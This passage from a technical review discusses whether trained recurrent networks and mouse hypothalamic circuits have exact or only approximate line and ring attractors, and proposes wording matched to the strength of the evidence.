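Noise may have contributed too. The normalised networks multiply the random noise by their update rate, which starts at about 0.1. If the same noise entered the gated networks without this scaling, it was about ten times as strong there. In the integration task, every step has its own target, so the learning signal doesn't have to cross a long silent delay. This fits with the gated networks having learned integration.

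### A ring with one stable point

In *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marraffa, Krause and colleagues examined one 256-unit network that other researchers had trained on many tasks. In one task, the network receives a direction as input, stores it, and responds when a fixation signal turns off. The researchers who first studied the network had found a circle of slow points during the memory period and called it a ring attractor.

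Marraffa and colleagues looked for an invariant surface that contains the circle. Starting from a known fixed point, their method finds the slowest or unstable directions and extends them into a curved surface, using polynomials fitted to simulated trajectories. A small set of equations describes the motion on this surface and is used in place of the whole network. Because the surface is invariant, this approach can establish more than a search for slow points can.

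In this network, Marraffa and colleagues started from a fixed point that repels states in two directions, and the surface was the set of states that flow away from it. They found two other fixed points on the surface, one stable and one unstable. Two trajectories run from the unstable point to the stable one, one on each side, and together form a closed loop. Near the stable point, states approached the loop faster than they moved along it, so Marraffa and colleagues conclude that the loop is normally hyperbolic and survives small changes to the weights.

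This is the same arrangement as on the ring with a constant push, so the network eventually loses the remembered direction. It can still do its task because the direction drifts only a little during the memory period.

The reduced equations may miss some detail. They are two cubic polynomials in two variables, so they can have at most nine isolated fixed points and could not reproduce a ring with, say, 12. The model's predicted trajectories also had errors of about 10%, so it might miss a shallow pair of extra fixed points. The loop's existence is therefore better supported than the exact number of fixed points on it. Marraffa and colleagues suggest that all networks trained on short-term memory share this mechanism, but one network is little evidence for that, especially since Ságodi and colleagues found so much variation in the number of fixed points.

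### Slow manifolds that store separate items

A network can use a slow manifold even when its task doesn't require it to store a graded value. In *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021) analysed 1,524 trained networks of 1,000 units each. Each network received two noisy stimuli, each derived from images of a handwritten 0 or 1 and followed by a delay, and then had to output the sum of the two digits.

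Each network had fixed random connections. Training adjusted only three readouts, which fed back into the network, rather than all the weights by gradient descent. The training rule corrected errors during the delays and the response but did not constrain the network the rest of the time.

To classify the networks, Ghazizadeh and Ching stopped each trial at the end of a delay and let the network run on without input.

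| Mechanism | Networks | Share | What happens if the delay continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fixed point | 703 | 46% | The state stays at a stable point that represents the digit |
| Indirect fixed point | 534 | 35% | The state drifts to a stable point that is the same for every stimulus |
| Limit cycle | 182 | 12% | The state settles into an oscillation |
| Mixed | 105 | 7% | The state reaches a fixed point or an oscillation, depending on the stimulus |

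In the indirect networks, the memory lay along slow directions leading to the shared stable point, where many eigenvalues were close to zero. These networks held the digit through delays up to twice as long as in training, then gradually lost it. The direct networks were almost unaffected by delays five times as long as in training.

The indirect networks tolerated much more noise in the first stimulus. Many still worked when the variance of the noise was more than ten times that of the stimulus, whereas the direct networks failed with modest amounts. The noise pushed the direct networks towards the stable point of the wrong digit, and they then reliably held the wrong answer. Stable points do protect a stored value from noise, but here the noise arrived with the stimulus, before the network had settled on a value.

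The starting weights strongly influenced the mechanism. Strong random feedback from the readouts mostly led to direct fixed points, and weak feedback led to indirect ones and limit cycles. The training rule also mattered, because the indirect mechanism appeared only when training left parts of the trial unconstrained. So even for a single task, good performance is not enough to infer a network's dynamics.

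These results are weaker evidence about continuous attractors than the title might suggest. The networks stored one of two digits at a time, so they needed only two well-separated slow paths, not a ring or line of distinguishable values. The delays were also short, at 50 steps of 0.1 time constants each, or about five times the time constant of a single unit.

### The effect of the tasks, sizes and training noise

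None of these studies found an exact continuum of fixed points. Numerical methods could not have confirmed one, because they can only show that the drift is below some measurable speed. The studies of stored angles show that slow rings with isolated fixed points, or with cycles, are common among networks that learn such tasks.

Some of this agreement comes from the choice of task. In all three studies of angles, the network has to report a position on a circle, so its states must distinguish those positions while it reports them. Ságodi and colleagues point out that a linear readout restricts the solutions further, since a memory based on oscillators may need a nonlinear readout. Their theory also excludes networks that pass activity along a chain, because these have no fixed correspondence between states and stored values. A task that scored the network only once, after a known delay, would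 make such solutions more likely.

The graded values in these studies were also all angles, so the studies did not test how trained networks handle a quantity that must be represented along a line, such as a running total. On a line, the state can leave the slow manifold through its ends.

The networks were also small. The ones that stored angles had at most 256 units, and most of them learned a single task. None of the networks in these studies learned from text. A larger network that stores many quantities at once might keep them on separate slow manifolds, or the quantities might interact, so that the drift of one could depend on the others.

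The training noise may matter most for the theory, because noise by itself favours the fast return to the ring that normal hyperbolicity requires. Both Ságodi and colleagues and Gu and colleagues added noise to the state during training. Without matched networks trained with no noise, we can't tell how much of the gap between fast and slow directions comes from the memory task and how much from the noise.

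## Whether "line attractor" is the right description

Researchers often say that a network has a line attractor when they find one direction along which its state changes slowly. The phrase can make any of four claims, and each takes more evidence than the one before:

1. *Activity near a line.* The states that the network visits lie close to a line.
2. *Slow points along a line.* The network's state barely moves from points on the line while its input stays constant.
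3. *An attracting slow line.* The line is a slow manifold. Trajectories on it stay on it, and nearby states return to it much faster than states move along it.
4. *An exact line attractor.* Every state on the attracting line is a fixed point.

The table gives what each claim predicts on its own, without noise. The same distinctions apply to rings.

| Claim | After a longer delay | After a push along the line | After a push off the line |
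|---|---|---|---|
| Activity near a line | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
| Slow points along a line | Little change at first, then no prediction | The state moves slowly from its new position | No prediction |
| An attracting slow line | The value drifts to a stable point or off an end | The value stays shifted for a while, then drifts | The state returns to the line with almost the same value |
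| An exact line attractor | No change | The value stays shifted | The state returns to the line and then stays still |

### How to test each claim

The easiest property to establish is that activity lies near a line. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which recorded states vary most, and if one direction accounts for nearly all the variation, the activity lies near a line. But this can also happen in a network with no memory. Suppose the units have no connections to one another and all receive the same changing input, each with its own fixed weight. Their joint state then moves back and forth along a line, but it returns to rest within a few of the units' time constants once the input stops.

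Researchers find slow points by starting from many states and adjusting each one until its speed falls below a threshold. A line of such points may still repel nearby states, or may just surround a single fixed point.

Showing that a network has an attracting slow line requires three separate tests. Activity that starts on the line must stay on it, activity pushed off the line in any direction must return to it, and at every point on the line, this return must be much faster than the drift along the line.

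For networks of ReLU units, Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, give a method that can help to test invariance. They use piecewise-linear networks of the kind that Schmidt and colleagues trained. Each combination of active and silent units defines a region of state space in which the update is linear. The method uses this to construct the set of states that flow away from a saddle:

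1. Find a saddle, using an earlier algorithm that locates fixed points and cycles.
2. In the saddle's own region, take the eigenvectors of the Jacobian whose eigenvalues have magnitudes above 1. The states that flow away from the saddle lie along them.
3. Sample points there and run them forward until they enter neighbouring regions.
4. Fit a flat or curved piece through the points in each new region, and repeat.

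Eisenmann and colleagues developed the method mainly to trace the boundaries between basins of attraction and to detect chaos. It also suits slow rings, because when a ring's fixed points are isolated, the curves that flow out of the saddles make up the whole ring. Tracing the ring this way gives better evidence that it is invariant than fitting a smooth curve through slow states, because the traced curves are computed from the network's equations.

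The method can't trace a slow line whose only fixed point is stable, because it needs a saddle or an unstable cycle to start from. It also assumes that the update is invertible, which Eisenmann and colleagues encourage with a penalty during training. They warn of numerical errors when time scales differ widely, because the sampled points then spread out mainly along the fast directions. Approximate line attractors have such widely separated time scales, although the problem should be smaller for a curve with only one outward direction.

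Only a proof from the equations can establish an exact line attractor. For most architectures that means an argument from symmetry or a direct calculation, as for the two-unit network. For a ReLU network, the question reduces to linear algebra. If the update in one region is z → Mz + h, the fixed points there satisfy

(I − M)z = h

The fixed points fill a line only if I − M has determinant exactly 0, the fixed-point equation still has a solution, and the line passes through the region. Computers store weights as finite binary fractions, so one can check these conditions in exact arithmetic.

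### Networks that classify reviews

The best-known claim of a line attractor in a trained language network comes from Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, standard ungated networks, and a simpler gated design called the update gate RNN to classify text as positive or negative. They trained each type separately on 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, 500,000 reviews from Yelp, and 11,855 sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, then analysed the networks that performed best.

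They explain the networks' behaviour by linearising the update near a fixed point. In this approximation, a word x that the network reads k steps before the end of a review changes the final state by

Σₐ λₐᵏ rₐ (ℓₐ · Jx)

Here J is the Jacobian of the update with respect to the input, and λₐ, rₐ and ℓₐ are the eigenvalues, right eigenvectors and left eigenvectors of the Jacobian with respect to the state. The product ℓₐ · Jx measures how strongly the word drives mode a, and rₐ is the direction in which the state then moves. When λₐ is close to 1, the word's effect hardly depends on when it came. For the slowest mode, positive and negative words had opposite effects, neutral words had almost none, and the state moved along the line of slow points. The network therefore roughly counts positive words and subtracts negative ones.

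#### How far the evidence reaches

The detailed measurements come from an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. Across 1,000 test reviews, two or three principal components accounted for about 90% of the variation in the network's state, so its activity lay near a low-dimensional surface, though not strictly a line.

The evidence for a line of slow points is strong. Maheswaranathan and colleagues started from states that the network had visited and minimised

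q = (1/N)·|h − F(h, 0)|²

where N is the number of units and F(h, 0) is the next state without input. They accepted a state as an approximate fixed point if q was below 10⁻⁸, which means that a typical unit changes by less than 0.0001 per step. For each architecture they found about 500 such points, spread along a curve that pointed in the direction of the readout weights.

This threshold can't distinguish a continuum from a few fixed points. If displacements shrink with a time constant of 1,000 steps, as they did along this line, every state up to 0.1 per unit away from a stable point passes the test. Maheswaranathan and colleagues report similar results with other thresholds but don't say which ones they tried.

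The slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens (roughly, words), and the next two had time constants of about 100. Over the length of an average Yelp review, about 175 words, the slowest mode keeps 84% of a displacement and the next two keep 17%. An attracting slow line requires such a gap, among other things, but this one is not very wide for the task. After 20 words, the two faster modes still keep 82%, so over a short stretch of text the network has three slow directions instead of one.

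In another test, the network started from randomly chosen states it had visited and ran without input. Its speed, relative to the size of the state, approached zero within a few steps. This too is weaker evidence of attraction than it seems, because the state can be moving slowly long before it reaches the line. A displacement of 10% of the state's size along a mode with a time constant of 100 tokens produces a relative speed of only 0.1% per step.

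The published time constants also don't determine the networks' long-run behaviour. Maheswaranathan and colleagues define the time constant as |1/ln|λ||, which is almost the same for eigenvalues of 0.999 and 1.001. If the slowest eigenvalue is below 1 at every point of the line, neighbouring values converge everywhere, and the line can have at most one fixed point. With a time constant of 1,000 tokens throughout, the difference between two stored values would shrink to 5% of its original size after 3,000 neutral words. If the eigenvalue is above 1 in some places, the line may have several stable points with unstable ones between them. Running the networks without input for 10,000 steps would help distinguish these possibilities.

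The evidence therefore shows that there are slow points along a line, and makes it plausible that they form a slow line that attracts nearby states. It doesn't show that trajectories stay on the line, or that a state pushed off it returns with the same stored value. It also doesn't support an exact continuum, but the study claims only "an approximate line attractor" in its abstract.

#### What the line leaves out

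A *bag-of-words* classifier, which adds up a score for each word and ignores word order, got 93.4% of Yelp reviews right, while the gated networks got between 95.1% and 95.8%. On IMDB, bag-of-words beat all four kinds of network. Integration along a line explains bag-of-words-level accuracy well, but not the gated networks' extra accuracy on Yelp, which may depend on phrases such as "not bad".

*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis (2020)* examines a GRU trained on an artificial version of the task and again finds a one-dimensional manifold of slow points with one eigenvalue close to 1. It also finds faster modes that carry the effects of modifier words. In this task, "extremely" modified only the next word, and "not" reversed the meaning of the next four. A displacement off the line can therefore be information that the network needs only briefly,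 rather than an error to correct.

The original ungated network trained on Yelp did not fit the common pattern. It had an unstable oscillation, and its accuracy, 93.0%, was slightly lower than that of the bag-of-words model.

The linear approximation also has a limited range. If one linearises the LSTM at the nearest fixed point before every step, the predicted next state is off by about 10% of its size. These errors build up over many steps, and the linearised LSTM classifies reviews much less accurately than the original. A linear network trained from scratch was only about 3% less accurate than the LSTM, so a linear memory is nearly enough for the task, but it doesn't exactly describe what the LSTM learned.

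### The case for keeping the name

Ságodi and colleagues argue that an inexact memory is still best understood as a continuous attractor with small imperfections. They give four conditions under which this is true:

- **C1**: network states correspond smoothly, and approximately one to one, to stored values.
- **C2**: the stored value drifts no faster than some limit.
- **C3**: the memory tolerates noise in the state.
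- **C4**: the memory tolerates small changes to the dynamics, such as changes to the weights.

C1 implies a manifold of states with the same shape as the stored variable, and C2 makes motion along it slow. C3 rules out directions in which small errors grow exponentially. Together, C3 and C4 are meant to make the manifold attracting and normally hyperbolic, because by Mañé's theorem no other kind survives every small change. Proposition 1 then guarantees an exact continuous attractor no further away than the maximum drift speed.

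A strict reading of C3 would exclude the most common solution, because most of the trained rings had saddles, where small errors along the ring grow. The condition makes sense if it applies only to errors across the ring, or to typical trajectories, which end at stable points.

Ságodi and colleagues assume that C3 and C4 hold in their networks because they trained them with state noise and stochastic gradient descent. Noisy training favours solutions that persist under changes about as large as a single update. But Mañé's theorem requires persistence under every sufficiently small change, so the gap they measured between eigenvalues is better evidence of normal hyperbolicity than the training method.

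They also describe the approximate continuous attractor as an "ideal pattern", a term from Chirimuuta's work on abstraction in neuroscience. An ideal pattern leaves out details that don't affect what one wants to explain. Memming compares the exact continuous attractor to a Platonic idea, which is useful because real objects near it behave approximately as it does.

This view is useful because it applies to many different flows. Over a short delay, a ring with 4 stable points, a ring with 12 and a limit cycle all hold an angle, add up velocity inputs and correct errors across the ring, and the same bound limits their drift. Classifying them by their fixed points would put them in three separate groups. Experimenters also can't refute the hypothesis just by finding slow changes in neural activity during a delay. For example, if a memory has to last 20 seconds and its drift has a time constant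 of 1,000 seconds, only 2% of a displacement disappears in those 20 seconds.

### Long delays

An attractor is by definition the set where states end up. On most slow rings, states linger all along the ring but end up only at its stable points, so the term "ring attractor" is incorrect if taken literally.

Ságodi and colleagues reply that behaviour takes place in finite time. This is a good answer when the name is used to explain what a network does during its task, because the discrete attractors then have almost no effect. But networks that do equally well over a trial can differ greatly over much longer delays. The reply is therefore a poor defence of using the name to predict what happens over such delays, and the name is safe to use only with a stated time scale.

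### Whether Proposition 1 is true by construction

Proposition 1 turns a slow manifold into a continuous attractor by subtracting the flow along it. One could object that this always works, since subtracting a slow flow from itself leaves no flow. An example shows how little the subtraction requires. Suppose that every state in a plane decays towards the origin with a time constant of 1,000:

dx/dt = −0.001x

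Nothing in this system resembles a ring, but a small change to its velocities can create a ring attractor. The change can be made near any circle of radius 0.5 around the origin, by adding a velocity equal to 0.001 times the nearest point on the circle. This added velocity has a magnitude of only 0.0005, but it makes every state on the circle a fixed point, and nearby states approach the circle with a time constant of 1,000.

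So it is easy for a system to be close to a continuous attractor if closeness is measured by speed alone. Proposition 1 is still informative because of its assumptions. The plane doesn't satisfy them, because displacements across the circle shrink no faster than displacements along it. Whether a trained network satisfies them has to be tested, and it may not. Its maximum drift speed also has to be measured, and may be large. Proposition 1 therefore provides a scale for how good an approximation is, but the evidence for calling something an approximate line attractor has to come from the gap in rates and from the tests for invariance and attraction.

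### Memories without a line of fixed points

A chain of 256 units, each feeding only the next, can hold a number perfectly for 255 steps and then lose it completely. It has no slow direction, and in a linear chain every eigenvalue of the Jacobian is 0. When trials are compared at the same time step, the chain's states lie exactly on a line, so someone using PCA could easily mistake it for a line attractor. A delay slightly longer than 255 steps would distinguish the two, because an approximate line attractor would lose only a little more of the value.

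Ságodi and colleagues exclude such chains with C1. This keeps their theorem correct but narrows it, because C1 already assumes much of what "line" means in "line attractor". They acknowledge that the theory doesn't rule out good solutions far from any continuous attractor, and they trained networks partly to look for such solutions.

Oscillating memories are a less clear case, because the extended version of Proposition 1 allows motion that does not affect the output. It requires that the output change smoothly with the state, and that every small change in output be achievable by a small change in the state. Otherwise the state could move quickly without changing the output much, and the drift in the output would no longer limit the speed that has to be cancelled.

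Two oscillators with the same period can meet these conditions if the network stores a value in the difference between their phases, as in the memories that Park and colleagues discuss. Such a memory is an approximate continuous attractor in the extended sense, but calling it a line or ring of fixed points would be misleading because its state never stops changing.

### The aggressive state of a mouse

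Neuroscientists also use the phrase for brains, where they must infer the flow from recordings. Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, fitted a piecewise-linear model to the activity of hypothalamic neurons in six male mice that met other mice. One dimension of the model had a time constant of more than 50 seconds, and activity along it rose as the animals progressed from sniffing to mounting to attack. Nair and colleagues found slow points along a line, and computed a "line attractor score" equal to log₂ of the ratio of the longest time constant to the second longest. They took scores above zero as a sign of a line attractor, but any model whose two longest time constants differ would score above zero, so only the size of the score is informative. *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching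 Linear Dynamical Systems (2024)* reanalyses some of the data with a model that also estimates its own uncertainty, and finds a high probability of slow points in the same region. Both results concern fitted models, and a good fit to recordings doesn't reliably show that a model has the right dynamics. In simulations of line attractors, *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models (2026)* finds that models recover the hidden state better with more interventions, varied in strength and irregular in timing.

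Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, performed such interventions on mice that had watched others fight. They used light to activate five neurons at a time, in two-second pulses 20 seconds apart. When the neurons belonged to the slow dimension, activity along it rose with each pulse, then fell only partway back. It stopped building up after the third pulse, as one would expect on a line with an end. When the neurons belonged to a faster dimension, the state briefly left the line and returned close to where it had been. If earlier pulses had moved it along the line, it returned to the new position instead of the original one. These responses are what one would expect from an attracting slow line, so "approximate line attractor" is a fair description over tens of seconds. The experiments don't support an exact line attractor,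 since activity leaked away between pulses and, in the earlier study, after the intruder had gone. The titles of this paper and of a companion study of female mice, Liu, Nair and colleagues (2024), *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, both omit "approximate".

### Which wording suits which evidence

If the only evidence is PCA, the accurate term is "one-dimensional activity" rather than "line attractor". If a search has found states with low speeds, "a line of slow points" describes them without implying attraction, and the speed threshold should be reported with it. "Approximate line attractor" suits a line that has also passed tests for invariance, return and a gap in rates, and it should be reported with the maximum drift speed or the time constant, along with the longest delay tested. The unqualified "line attractor" is best kept for systems whose equations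 imply a continuum of fixed points, such as the two-unit network.

By this standard, the sentiment networks have a line of slow points with time constants of about 1,000 tokens, and probably an approximate line attractor. Later descriptions are sometimes stronger. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem (2026)* summarises the finding as "a line of stable fixed points". Fixed points on an invariant line can all be stable only if they form a continuum, because otherwise there must be a fixed point that is not stable between two neighbouring stable ones.

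*Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* describes the hypothesized line attractor as a "closely packed sequence of stable points" along the axis that represents a choice. That could accurately describe a slow line with many wells. But the paper also predicts that each pulse of evidence shifts the state along the axis in proportion to the pulse's strength. With separate wells, pulses too weak to cross the ridge between them would have no lasting effect, so the prediction holds only for strong pulses or short gaps between pulses.

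Some definitions are so broad that the term means little. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Differential Manifold Perspective and Universality Analysis of Continuous Attractors*, call any set of fixed points a continuous attractor if each is stable, where "stable" means only that nearby states stay nearby. A single isolated stable point meets this definition, and so does a network that copies its state unchanged and corrects no errors.

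Tian and colleagues also report that the singular values of common classification networks separate into distinct levels, and suggest on this basis that continuous attractors may be ubiquitous. A singular value measures how much one pass through a network stretches or shrinks a displacement, not how long the displacement lasts under repeated updates. For example, an update that copies the first of two units into the second and resets the first to zero has a singular value of 1, but applying it twice sets both units to zero, whatever their starting values.
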